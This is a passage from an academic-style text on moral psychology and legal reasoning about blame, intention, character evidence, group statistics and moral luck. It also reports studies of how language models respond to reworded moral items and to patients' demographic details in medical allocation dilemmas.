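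Facts about the agent strongly affect moral judgments. In the experiment with punishment tokens described earlier, people punished agents far more when the agents meant harm. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) presented everyday traffic scenes and varied the kind of driver, whether the driver obeyed the rules and whether there was a collision. The kind of driver strongly and consistently affected the judgments of both professional ethicists and laypeople, while the other two factors had less reliable effects. But their idea of a good or bad driver combines purpose with character, as in their examples of someone rushing an injured passenger to hospital and someone speeding while drunk. The result therefore doesn't show how much intention matters by itself.

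### Whether people revise blame evenly

Malle and colleagues expect people to revise their blame when they learn more, because accusing someone is risky and others will ask for grounds. It is acceptable to call an act "just wrong" without being able to explain why, but much less acceptable to say that someone deserves blame without explaining why. People who expect to justify an accusation have a motive to keep track of their grounds for it, and to withdraw it if those grounds turn out to be false.

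In six experiments published in 2019, Monroe and Malle asked participants to judge how much blame someone deserved for a violation, then told them something new about its cause or the agent's state of mind and asked them to judge again. Participants raised and lowered blame symmetrically, by amounts that depended on what they had learned, even when a second task occupied their attention. This is evidence against the view that people mainly want somebody to blame, which predicts that facts that make an act look worse should affect them more than facts that make it look better. However, a bias did appear when participants judged members of another group.

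Research on moral impressions more generally has found asymmetries in both directions. Siegel (2018) describes decades of studies in which people revised their impressions more after negative information than after positive information. Much of this work, Siegel notes, used written descriptions of extreme and rare acts such as theft or violence. Siegel proposes that people hold beliefs about apparently bad agents less firmly, which would let them repair a relationship if the bad impression turned out to be wrong. Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) found a "positivity bias" when new information reframed what people had already read, partly because it led them to attribute the behaviour to external causes.

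Differences in the type of information participants received may explain some of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues point out that earlier studies typically showed participants a series of different acts. If Maya breaks her promise to Tom and later returns a lost wallet, returning the wallet is evidence about her character but doesn't explain why she broke the promise. Learning that she was in hospital does explain it, and can remove the grounds for blame altogether.

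An asymmetry is therefore not always a bias, because a complete excuse should change a verdict more than a slightly aggravating detail. To find out whether people update evenly, experimenters have to compare facts of similar strength. They could also compare people who learn at the start that an act was an accident with people who first believe it was deliberate and then learn that it was an accident. Both groups end up with the same facts, so if the second group still blames the agent more, its members have not fully revised their first verdict.

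### Blaming first and asking later

On a rival view, people blame first and then interpret the facts to fit the blame. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, call such theories "blame-early" and contrast them with "blame-late" theories, in which people work out what was in someone's mind before blaming them. *Blaming Mindreaders* describes a similar "blame-first" model, in which people hold an agent responsible before deciding whether the act was intentional, and the first judgment can influence the second.

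The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Joshua Knobe published in 2003. In the story he gave participants, the chairman of a company approves a program that will raise profits and harm the environment, saying that he cares only about profits. The program then harms the environment. 82% of participants said that the chairman harmed it intentionally. When Knobe changed "harm" to "help" throughout the story, only 23% said that the chairman helped the environment intentionally. In both versions, the chairman foresaw the effect on the environment and didn't care about it.

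People could have given these answers without blaming the chairman first. In the Path Model, an observer notices that something bad happened before she asks about intention, so the badness of the event could affect her answer before she decides whether to blame him.

Other findings suggest that the later questions can influence the earlier ones. *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* reports three experiments in which people thought someone with relevant knowledge contributed more to causing an outcome than someone without it who did the same thing, even though nobody acted immorally or meant any harm. Participants could think of more ways the knowledgeable person might have prevented the outcome, which appeared to explain the difference. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the 2014 theory, argues that people may go back and forth between blame and causation instead of settling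 one question at a time.

Victim blaming is harder to fit into the Path Model. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, discuss it as a possible exception to standard models of blame. Malle and colleagues cite a study in which people who focused on what a rape victim could have done differently thought she was better able to prevent the attack, and blamed her more. Under the model, an observer should never reach the question of her capacity to prevent the attack, because the attacker caused the harm intentionally and she had no obligation to prevent his crime. Either some people start from a wish to blame her, or they skip the question about obligation because they can so easily imagine her acting differently.

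Monroe and Malle's results count against the view that all reasoning about cause and intention is an excuse for blame people have already assigned. If that were so, a new mitigating fact would have little effect. The results leave room for a weaker view, that people accept clear facts but interpret doubtful ones against someone they already dislike. Outside the laboratory, facts about intention are often doubtful because, as with Maya, the main evidence is the person's own account of what they meant.

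### How much a new fact should count

A judge should respond to a new fact only as far as she has reason to believe it. Suppose Maya messages Tom that she was in hospital. Suppose also that one in ten people who break such a promise had a real emergency, that all of them say so, and that a fifth of the others invent one. Among 100 people who break a promise, 10 will then report a real emergency and 18 a false one, so the chance that Maya is telling the truth is 10/28, or about 36%. If she also shows Tom a discharge letter, which everyone with a real emergency has and only one in a hundred of the others could forge, the chance rises to 10/10.9, or about 92%.

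A judge who lowers her blame only slightly after reading the message may therefore be updating correctly. She may also have good reason to doubt Maya's excuses more than Maya's confessions, since people have more to gain from inventing excuses. In an experiment, this doubt would look like a bias toward blame unless the experimenter made clear that the facts were certain. If Maya's husband confirms the story but knows only what she told him, his confirmation adds no evidence.

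The fact must also bear on the question the judge is answering. If Maya stayed with her father because he had collapsed, she has a justification, and breaking the promise was probably not wrong. If the medicine confused her, she has an excuse. Leaving Tom without a lift may still have been wrong, but it makes little sense to blame her for it. Brink and Nelkin (2024) describe blame and excuse as inversely related. They add that it can be inappropriate to blame people who are blameworthy, for example if the accuser has done the same thing. If Tom has stood Maya up twice himself, he may have a reason to keep quiet, but that does not make her less blameworthy.

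Experiments show that people separate these questions too. *Mental states* (Kupfer, 2026) summarises research by Fiery Cushman in which people judged an action wrong mainly to the extent that the agent wanted harm and believed it would occur. Their judgments of blame and punishment depended much more on what actually happened. A fact can therefore change one of these judgments and leave another almost the same without inconsistency. This makes studies hard to compare, because researchers use "moral judgment" for what Malle (2021) calls a strikingly diverse set of measurements.

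A subtler error is counting one fact twice. Suppose Maya knew that the road to the airport was often blocked, and left too late. An observer might hold her more responsible because she could have foreseen the delay. If he also decides that her knowledge made her more of a *cause* of the missed flight, and adds blame for that, he may have used the same fact at two steps of the model. Participants in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* gave knowledgeable people a larger causal role. This was not necessarily a mistake, because someone who uses "cause" to mean roughly "had control over" is already taking knowledge into account. The error is treating Maya's foresight and her causal role as independent grounds for blame. People make a similar error when they infer from a bad result that the agent must have been careless, and then blame her for both.

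### Models that miss a changed fact

Most of the experiments on language models described so far changed something irrelevant and checked whether the verdict stayed the same. A responsiveness test instead changes a relevant fact and checks whether the verdict changes. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, ran one with 30 short descriptions of good and bad behaviour from earlier studies. They changed a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter, to give it a different meaning.

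They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded items from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, ten times each. These are average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model:

| Original wording | Changed wording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| campaigned to release *wrongfully* convicted prisoners | *rightfully* convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
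| cut off an elder's beard to *shame* him | to *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| *took a shortcut* on a marathon course in order to win | *ran* on the course | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| set traps to kill *stray cats* | *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| helped a man in a wheelchair *cross* a busy intersection | *into* a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

GPT-4o-mini rated running a marathon in order to win as almost the worst thing a person could do. People's average rating changed sign in 8 of the 30 pairs, while GPT-4o-mini's never did.

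People's average ratings changed by 2.20 points per item. The models' ratings changed less, by an average of 0.42 points for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur. Centaur is a version of Llama that its developers had trained on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments, but the extra training made hardly any difference here.

Ambiguity in the items can't account for the whole gap. The instructions told both people and models that surprising words were not mistakes, though a reader might still take "shave" for a slip and correct it. Some of the human participants seem to have read carelessly too. The average human rating for helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection was still positive, perhaps because many participants read "across". People's ratings also varied more on the reworded items. Attentive readers probably changed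 their ratings by more than the averages suggest, which would make the models look worse by comparison.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalise from similar wording, not similar meaning. This fits GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings hardly changed when the items were reworded, better than it fits Llama and Centaur. Those two changed their ratings about half as much as people did, and their ratings on the reworded items still correlated with people's (0.64 and 0.61). On the original items, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at between 0.97 and 0.99, so a researcher who tested only those items would have concluded that the models judge almost exactly as people do.

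All four models are well behind current models, which can reason at length before answering. A model that spells out what the marathon runner did is less likely to mistake him for a cheat, so the failure may have shrunk considerably. The MORPH-1K results for newer models don't show whether it has, because Kilov and colleagues added only irrelevant material to their cases, so a model that overlooked the difference between "wrongfully" and "rightfully" would lose no points.

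Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers still lack a general method for testing whether models identify the relevant features of a new case, because current evaluations cover only the features their designers anticipated. They also warn that a model can mention a consideration without using it in its reasoning. Reworded pairs avoid this second problem because they measure the verdict itself, but someone still has to decide which changes should matter and how much.

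### Noticing that a fact is missing

A judge can also fail by giving a verdict before she has the facts she needs. One of the five tasks in the 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues was to say what further information would help. In the published cases, evaluators significantly preferred the answers of DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to the human ones. They showed no clear preference between the human answers and those of OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The four models' advantages were small. DeepSeek's score of 0.22 means that a reader would choose its answer over the human one about 55% of the time.

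However, every model got a hint from the question that something might be missing. A person who asks a chatbot whether Maya treated Tom badly gives it no such hint, and the model may simply answer. To measure this, researchers would have to leave out a decisive fact, ask only for a verdict, and count how often the model asks for the fact or makes its verdict depend on it. They would also need cases where nothing important is missing, because otherwise a model that always asks for more information would get a perfect score.

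Kilov and colleagues say this subject has been neglected, and name a 2023 study by Pyatkin and others as a notable exception. Pyatkin's team trained a program to ask clarifying questions about everyday moral situations, and rewarded it more for questions whose possible answers would lead to different verdicts. This standard is sensible, because a question is not worth asking if every answer would lead to the same verdict.

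The Path Model suggests which questions to ask. Malle and colleagues predict that people who know little about an event will ask who caused it, then whether it was intentional, and only then about reasons. If Tom complains to a chatbot that Maya never came, the most useful reply is probably to ask whether she forgot or decided not to come. If she decided not to, the chatbot should ask why. If she forgot, her reasons are irrelevant, and the chatbot should ask whether anything made it hard for her to remember.

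## The record and group membership of the person judged

Maya's hospital stay and her reasons for staying at home are part of the story of Tom's missed flight, but her age, her race or a fraud conviction from ten years earlier would not be. Such facts can still be informative, but courts and hospitals often restrict or forbid their use.

Suppose money disappears from the till of a shop with ten employees, and one of them, Leo, has a conviction for theft. The conviction may be evidence about who took the money. If Leo did take it, the conviction may also affect how much punishment he deserves. Even if it is relevant to both questions, using it against him may be unfair.

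Leo's theft conviction is some evidence that he took the money. If one of the ten employees took it, and someone with a theft conviction is five times as likely to have done so as someone without, the chance that it was Leo is 5/(5 + 9), or about 36%, compared with 7% for each of his nine colleagues. His record makes him the most likely suspect, but he is still probably innocent.

### What a jury may hear about a defendant's past

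In an American federal court, a prosecutor could not use the conviction to argue that Leo is a thief and therefore probably took the money. Rule 404 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* bars using character evidence to prove that a person "acted in accordance with the character or trait" on a particular occasion. Maimin, Algor and Moore (2026) explain in *2nd Circ. Clarifies When Prior Good Acts May Be Admissible* that courts have also used the rule to exclude past good conduct that a defendant offers as a sign that he acted lawfully.

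The ban exists partly because jurors may give a record too much weight, treating a 36% chance as near certainty. They may also worry less about convicting an innocent man if they think he belongs in prison anyway. And if the police arrested Leo because of his record, a jury that treats the record as further proof counts it twice.

The ban covers one line of reasoning, and a court can admit the same conviction for another purpose, such as proving motive, intent, knowledge or identity. If the thief opened the till with an unusual trick that Leo had used before, the earlier theft helps to identify Leo as the thief. The ban also has exceptions. A criminal defendant may present evidence of his own good character, which allows the prosecutor to answer it, and separate rules allow evidence of similar past acts in sexual assault and child molestation cases.

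Rule 403, which applies more widely, lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers, including unfair prejudice, substantially outweigh its value as proof. All good evidence against Leo hurts his case, so prejudice is unfair only when it tends to lead the jury to decide on an improper ground, such as dislike of him. Because the dangers must substantially outweigh the evidence's value, the rule favors letting it in.

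In practice, the permitted and forbidden purposes are hard to separate. A prosecutor may say that an old drug sale proves intent, when the actual reasoning is that someone who sold drugs once is the sort of person who would do it again. In *Trial by Character*, Bavli (2026) estimates that as many as 40–48% of decisions to admit other-acts evidence under Rule 404 misapply the rule, despite a 2020 amendment.

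### Why the same conviction counts at sentencing

Once a jury has found Leo guilty of taking the money, the judge has to decide how severely to punish him. His record counts in that decision, though nobody needs it any longer to work out whether he did it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's current *Guidelines Manual* (effective November 1, 2025) has a chapter on criminal history, which helps determine the recommended sentencing range.

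The Commission describes the rules for calculating that range as neutral with respect to the defendant's race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status. The calculation also generally leaves out education, vocational skills, employment record and family ties. But the range is advisory, and a federal statute requires judges to consider the defendant's history and characteristics before choosing a sentence. A judge may therefore still consider family ties, such as Leo's care for his sick mother, but may not give him a longer sentence because of his race.

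People disagree about whether a criminal record affects what someone deserves. Suppose Leo gets a longer sentence for a second theft because of his first. He has already served his sentence for the first theft, so the extra months look like a second punishment for it. Defenders of the longer sentence reply that the extra months are for the new theft, which is worse because he committed it after a court had warned him.

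Others defend the practice as a way of preventing crime, since people with records are more likely to offend again. But the same argument would support counting sex, which the guidelines exclude, because men commit more crimes than women. Part of the difference may be that Leo chose to steal, and this was proved in court, whereas he didn't choose his sex. Choice can't be the whole explanation, though, because people can change their creed, and the guidelines exclude that too.

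A record can also carry information about a group. If police search people in one neighbourhood more often than in another, two people who behave identically can end up with different records, and a judge may treat them differently because of those records without ever looking at race or income.

### Accuracy and the claim to be judged as an individual

Many people object to judging Leo by the crime rate of a group he belongs to, even when the rate is accurate, because it mostly reflects what other people did, while his conviction at least reflects something he did.

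The argument for using group statistics is that a judge who ignores true information makes more mistakes. Suppose that 20% of accused people in one group are guilty and 10% in another, and that a witness is nine times as likely to identify a guilty person as an innocent one. After such an identification, a member of the first group is 69% likely to be guilty and a member of the second 50%. If the court's standard is "more likely than not", it will rule against only the member of the first group. Someone who wants as few wrong verdicts as possible will accept this difference, and can add that every wrong verdict is also an injustice to an individual.

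The objection to it is that innocent members of the first group run a higher risk of a false verdict because of other people's crimes, and can do nothing to lower it. A well-known puzzle in legal philosophy illustrates the objection without involving race. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to have got in without paying, so the organiser could apparently sue any of them and win, though hardly anyone thinks he should.

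A witness who saw one spectator climb the fence would change most people's minds, even if her evidence raised the probability only a little. One explanation is that her testimony depends on what that spectator did. If he had paid at the gate, she probably wouldn't have seen him on the fence, but the number of unpaid seats would have been almost the same.

Defenders of statistical evidence reply that we trust a witness only because people in her position are usually right, which is itself a fact about a group. This is a good objection to the view that individual evidence is free of statistics, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that a verdict against someone should rest on something connected to his own conduct.

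How much group membership matters also depends on the other evidence. If the evidence against the two accused people were 900 times as likely if they were guilty as if they were innocent, their probabilities of guilt would be 99.6% and 99.0%, and the group would hardly matter. It matters most when the other evidence is weak, which is also when an innocent person has the least evidence to offer in reply.

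Leo's conviction and an accurate crime rate can both pass the evidence test and still be unfair to use, so passing the test is not enough to make a factor acceptable.

### Names that signal race

Few people would defend letting a victim's race affect whether it is permissible to sacrifice him. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should count in decisions to harm someone for a greater good. They found that 87% said race should not count and 87% said nationality should not, but only 38% said age should not.

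The researchers then gave 88 other students a version of Push in which the large man's death saves 100 people. For half the students, the man was Tyrone Payton and the 100 were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the rest, he was Chip Ellsworth III and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The scenarios didn't mention race, but the researchers expected readers to think of Tyrone as Black and Chip as White. The students rated the act and general principles, such as the claim that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save more people.

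Politically liberal participants were more willing to endorse the sacrifice, and the principle behind it, when the victim was Chip. More conservative participants showed no reliable difference. The same pattern appeared in a study of 176 people who read about throwing a badly injured man off an overcrowded lifeboat, with only the victim's name varied. For people one standard deviation more liberal than average, the published statistics imply an effect size (d) of about 1.0 in the trolley study and 0.5 in the lifeboat study, which was larger and cleaner.

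Some participants may have been reacting to class as well as race, because "Chip Ellsworth III" also sounds rich. In the lifeboat study, 79% of those asked guessed that Chip was White and 64% that Tyrone was Black, and the result held when the analysis included only participants who made these guesses.

When Uhlmann and colleagues asked some of the lifeboat participants whether they would have answered differently if the man had been another race, 92% said no. In another study, 38 students judged both trolley cases, one after the other. Their two answers were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98), and all wrote that race should not be a factor.

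The influence of race fails the reflection test about as clearly as any factor could. The students' consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because some may have just repeated their first answer. That study also reports the same political difference in first reactions, but its analysis appears to have treated each person's two nearly identical answers as independent. If each person were counted once, the difference would probably not be statistically significant.

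In a study of 144 students during the Iraq War, conservatives were more accepting of a military attack that killed civilians when the victims were Iraqi than when they were American, while liberals showed no reliable difference. But American troops caused the Iraqi deaths and Iraqi insurgents caused the American deaths, so the students may have been judging the two sides in the war rather than the nationality of the victims.

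### Social details in medical dilemmas given to language models

Researchers have run similar tests on language models, mostly using cases about patients. Sorin, Korfiatis and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-Demographic Modifiers Shape Large Language Models' Ethical Decisions*, gave nine open models 100 medical dilemmas, each a yes-or-no choice between two ethical principles. An earlier version, *Socio-Demographic Bias in Large Language Models Alters Ethical Decision-Making in Healthcare*, lists the principles as autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), justice and utilitarianism. The models answered each dilemma with and without 53 social details, ten times each.

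All nine models changed some of their answers. Mentioning a high income made them choose the utilitarian option more often, and mentioning a marginalised group made them favour autonomy. With about half a million answers, though, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant. It is also hard to tell from these results whether anyone would be treated worse. Giving more weight to a marginalised patient's autonomy could mean respecting her refusal of an operation, or failing to offer her one she needs.

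For *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) had a chat version of GPT-5 make 30,618 choices in October 2025 about which of two patients should get a resource, such as an early appointment at a specialist clinic. The instructions stated that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. The table gives the estimated chance that the model would choose the first patient in a pair when the two differed in only one respect, averaged over both orders of presentation.

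| Comparison | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|
| Indigenous rather than White | 80.7% |
| Black rather than White | 66.3% |
| Woman rather than man | 56.8% |
| Unemployed rather than in hourly work | 47.4% |
| Aged 90 rather than 60 | 41.1% |
| Major donor rather than non-donor | 32.0% |
| High-status professional rather than hourly worker | 30.5% |

The percentages understate the influence of race because the model also tended to pick whichever patient came first in the prompt, doing so 76.6% of the time overall. When it would have picked the first patient anyway, race could add little to that patient's chances. Without this tendency, the published odds ratio for Indigenous patients (16.5) would correspond to a 94% chance of being picked.

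Hospitals have often favored wealthy and well-connected patients, and this model did the opposite. Some ethicists would defend part of the pattern, because they think the worst-off should have priority. But that principle doesn't explain why the model was slightly less likely to choose an unemployed patient than an hourly worker. The model also disadvantaged 90-year-olds, even though the instructions ruled out a difference in expected benefit.

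Occupation mattered most when the resource was financial support from a hospital foundation. An investment banker probably needs such help less, and the instructions held only clinical need equal. Considering occupation could therefore pass the evidence test here, but the same defence doesn't work for a specialist appointment.

Gandhi and Balas acknowledge that forcing a choice probably made the effects larger. Because the model could not toss a coin or refer the decision to a doctor, even a slight preference could settle a tie.

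*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied the patient's social group. The models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients, and mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. These are medical recommendations, not moral judgments, but they show that models do not always favor the less privileged patient.

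### Who gets the kidney

Race and donations have no obvious bearing on who should receive treatment. A patient's age and drinking are harder to set aside, because they may affect how much good a treatment does, and drinking may also make the patient more responsible for needing it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares how models and people weigh such facts when two patients need the same kidney. It uses scenarios and human answers from earlier studies, and tests models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all now superseded.

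When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly preferred the younger patient and the lighter drinker, as most people did. They agreed less with people about dependents. Most people favored the patient with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favored the one with fewer.

The differences were larger when these facts favored different patients. In one set of comparisons, 289 people and the models chose between patients who were 30 or 70, drank rarely or heavily, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but they might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or cancer history. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

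Another set of scenarios included the number of serious crimes each patient had committed. People were willing to weigh a criminal record against child dependents or drinking, but the models often did not. A record doesn't predict how well a transplant will work, so it could matter only to what the patient deserves or to their value to others. Courts decide what a crime deserves through sentencing, which includes a hearing and a right of appeal, but a kidney patient who loses a place because of an old conviction gets neither.

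Dickerson and colleagues also offered the option of flipping a coin instead of choosing, which people used fairly often and most models almost never used. Training on 3,960 human choices brought some smaller models closer to people. Qwen 3 14B's accuracy in predicting new choices rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple statistical program's. But the weight people give to different factors may be unfair, and a model trained on their choices can learn the same unfairness.

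Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, separated responsibility from fairness. They gave 12 newer models cases from an earlier study of people, testing seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning. In these cases, Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while Patient B has, for example, smoked or drunk heavily, which may have contributed to his kidney disease. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated B's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.42 on average, and the models rated it at 4.43.

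People and models disagreed about what should follow. In a second set of cases, where B had since given up the habit, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to A. Models using extended reasoning did so only 9.4% of the time, and the others 24.7%. Most models chose at random instead. Models also agreed more strongly that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of B's behaviour, averaging 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.9 for people. Models that rated B highly responsible but still chose at random usually acknowledged his responsibility in their written reasoning, but put fairness or equal treatment first.

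Under their position, as under the rule against character evidence, a fact can be relevant and still be excluded from the decision. This is a respectable view in medical ethics, and the human majority doesn't prove it wrong. The earlier models had almost never flipped a coin. These models probably randomised more readily because Hosseini and colleagues made the two patients alike in every other way and stated that B's past behaviour would make no medical difference, which left nothing else to base a decision on.

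The models also rated B much less responsible when he had no access to information about the risks, whereas people's ratings hardly changed. Under the Path Model of blame, the models' response is more sensible, because someone who could not have known about a danger had less chance to avoid it.

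## How things turned out

People only partly control what happens after they act. Suppose Sally and John both drink too much at a bar and drive home. Sally hits and kills a child who stumbles in front of her car, while John gets home safely. Kneer and Machery use these two drivers in *No luck for moral luck* (2019) to introduce a puzzle about blame.

According to the control principle, people are morally responsible only for what they can control. Sally and John could each control how much they drank and whether they drove, but not whether a child would be in the road, so the principle implies that they are equally to blame. But philosophers have usually assumed that most people who compare the two will blame Sally more. The principle and that judgment both sound plausible, but they contradict each other.

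Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named this problem moral luck in two 1976 papers. Nagel used the term for cases in which we judge a person for an aspect of what she does that depends on factors beyond her control. He thought such cases were so common that applying the control principle consistently would leave little to judge anyone for. Martin and Cushman (2016) name four types of moral luck: constitutive luck in what sort of person someone is, circumstantial luck in the situations she faces, causal luck in how earlier events determine what she does, and resultant luck in how her actions turn out. Psychologists have mostly studied resultant luck, the only kind in which Sally and John differ.

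Williams was more interested in how luck looks to the person who acted. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander doesn't feel, and we would think less of the driver if he shrugged it off. Williams doubted that anyone could keep morality free from luck. Kneer and Machery quote his remark that accepting such a view "cannot leave the concept of morality where it was".

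### Wrongness, blame and punishment

The law can punish drunk drivers very differently depending on what they hit. Cushman (2008) notes in *Crime and punishment* that a drunk driver in Massachusetts who hit a tree could expect a $250 fine, while one who killed a girl faced two and a half to fifteen years in prison. Equal penalties don't seem right either, since few people would fine a driver $250 for killing a child or imprison him for years for hitting a tree.

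In Cushman's experiments, mentioned earlier, outcomes mattered more for blame and punishment than for wrongness. He wrote eight sets of short stories, varying the agent's belief, the agent's desire and the outcome independently. In one set, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The stories differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will burn it, and whether her partner is burned or happens to let go in time. Four groups of 160 people each answered a different question about the agents. The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each factor explained.

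| Judgment | Agent's belief | Agent's desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong the act was | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Whether it was permissible | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame the agent deserved | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment the agent deserved | 38% | 30% | 20% |

These shares come from squared differences, which make small effects look smaller. Their square roots show that the outcome shifted ratings of wrongness about a fifth as far as the agent's belief did, ratings of blame about two thirds as far, and ratings of punishment slightly further than that.

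Cushman proposed that people use two processes. In one, they start with a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start with an act and consider what the agent had in mind. He tested this with new versions in which somebody always got hurt. If Jenny's partner let go in time, the partner then picked up a different piece of hot metal and was burned anyway. People thought an agent who had tried and failed to cause harm deserved markedly less blame when the victim was hurt in some other way than when nobody was hurt. Ratings of wrongness fell only slightly.

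On Cushman's account, the first process leads people to clear Jenny because something else caused the burn. When nobody is hurt, that process doesn't apply, and the second leads people to condemn her for what she intended. This may explain the result, but it doesn't justify it. Jenny tried just as hard to burn her partner in both versions, and she had nothing to do with the second piece of metal. Even someone who thinks Sally is more to blame than John has no reason to blame Jenny less because of an unrelated accident.

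### Judging the lucky and the unlucky together

Cushman's participants saw each story with only one ending. Kneer and Machery compared people who read one ending with people who read both. In their main story, a mother is running a bath for her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand by the tub and leaves the room for five minutes. In one ending the mother, called Anna, returns to find her son dead in the water, while in the other she is called Beth and finds her son where she left him.

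Of the 291 participants, 196 judged only one mother and 95 judged both. The effect sizes show how much more harshly people judged Anna.

| Judgment | Effect in separate groups (d) | Effect when the same person judged both (d) | Share who rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

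The differences for permissibility could be due to chance in both designs. Kneer and Machery also asked 89 other people to compare the mothers directly. Of these, 87% agreed that the two were equally blameworthy, but only 52% agreed that they deserved equal punishment.

They conclude that there is no puzzle about blame, because most people who compare the two agents don't blame the unlucky one more. They suggest that the few contrary answers might be statistical noise. But random errors should go in both directions, and the average shifted against Anna by more than chance would explain, so some people probably do think she is more to blame.

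The result for blame is also weaker than the table suggests. The published test statistic for the separate groups gives a d of about 0.30 by the standard formula, not 0.39. That makes the fall to 0.24 small, and the same minority could be responsible for most of the effect in both designs. The evidence that comparison reduces the effect is clearer for wrongness.

The wording of the question may also have helped produce agreement. Kneer and Machery asked how blameworthy each mother was *for leaving her son alone*, which both mothers did, rather than how much blame Anna deserved for her son's death. Cushman simply asked how much blame the agent deserved. Kneer and Machery mention unpublished findings that judgments of "blame" depend more on outcomes than judgments of who is "blameworthy" do. This may explain why blame resembled punishment in Cushman's study and wrongness in theirs.

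A similar pattern appeared in a case about a toymaker who uses paint without testing it, although the supplier has had problems with lead. In one version, three children die of lead poisoning. Of 320 people who judged both versions, 83% gave both the same blame rating and 55% gave both the same punishment rating. In two earlier studies that let people judge both agents, about two thirds rated them the same.

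Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten further experiments with 2,043 people. In one story, a strawberry farmer spends money on kitchens for her workers instead of on flood barriers. The outcome had an effect of 0.70 on blame and 1.18 on punishment among people who read one ending, and 0.49 and 0.63 among people who read both. In another story, a man tests his car by speeding through an intersection, and 86% of those who read both endings blamed him equally in each. For each story, only about half of participants gave the two endings equal punishment ratings.

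The two flood endings differ in more than luck. In one, a worker and his two children die slowly and painfully, and in the other, the workers enjoy their new kitchens. Readers may have given the lucky farmer some credit for the kitchens, which could be why blame fell less in that experiment.

Nearly all of these participants were Americans recruited online. Kneer and Machery say that most research on moral luck concerns Westerners. They name one important exception, a study by Barrett and colleagues (2016), which found that small-scale societies differ in how much weight they give intentions in moral judgment. Where intentions matter less, outcomes may matter more, even when people compare two agents directly.

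### Hindsight or evidence

The same-facts test can't settle how to interpret these results, because the child's death is a fact about Sally's case and the dispute is over whether that fact is morally relevant.

Kneer and Machery think the outcome affects judgments of wrongness and blame mostly through hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as having been more likely once it has happened. People who had read about Anna put the likelihood of an accident at 59% on average, and people who had read about Beth put it at 47%. Both groups thought the mother knew and believed about the same things, but those who had read about Anna were more inclined to say she *should* have known an accident was likely. They judged her more negligent, and therefore judged her act more wrong. Nobes and colleagues (2023) likewise found that outcomes affect blame and wrongness mainly through perceived negligence.

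Participants gave these probability estimates after they had judged the mother, so they may have chosen numbers to fit their verdicts, as blame-first theories would predict. Kneer and Skoczeń ran a better test by telling participants that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The effect of the outcome on negligence then fell from 0.61 to 0.28, which could be due to chance, and the effect on blame fell from 0.70 to 0.38. So probability estimates do seem to cause part of the effect. They may account for more of it than these figures suggest, because over half of the participants still gave estimates above 5%.

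Two other remedies had mixed results. Asking people to estimate the chance of a flood before they learned the ending made little difference. Showing them both endings and telling them which one happened cut the effect on blame from 0.94 to 0.48.

A higher estimate after an accident is not always a mistake, though. By the evidence test, a bad outcome may properly change a verdict if it is good evidence of carelessness. Kupfer calls this reasoning from the outcome to the agent's mind "backwards inference". Suppose that half of drivers are careful and hit someone on one trip in 100,000, while the other half are careless and hit someone on one trip in 10,000. If we learn only that a driver has hit someone, the chance that he was careless rises from 50% to 10/11, or about 91%, so the accident is strong evidence of carelessness. If we learn only that he got home safely, the chance stays close to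 50%.

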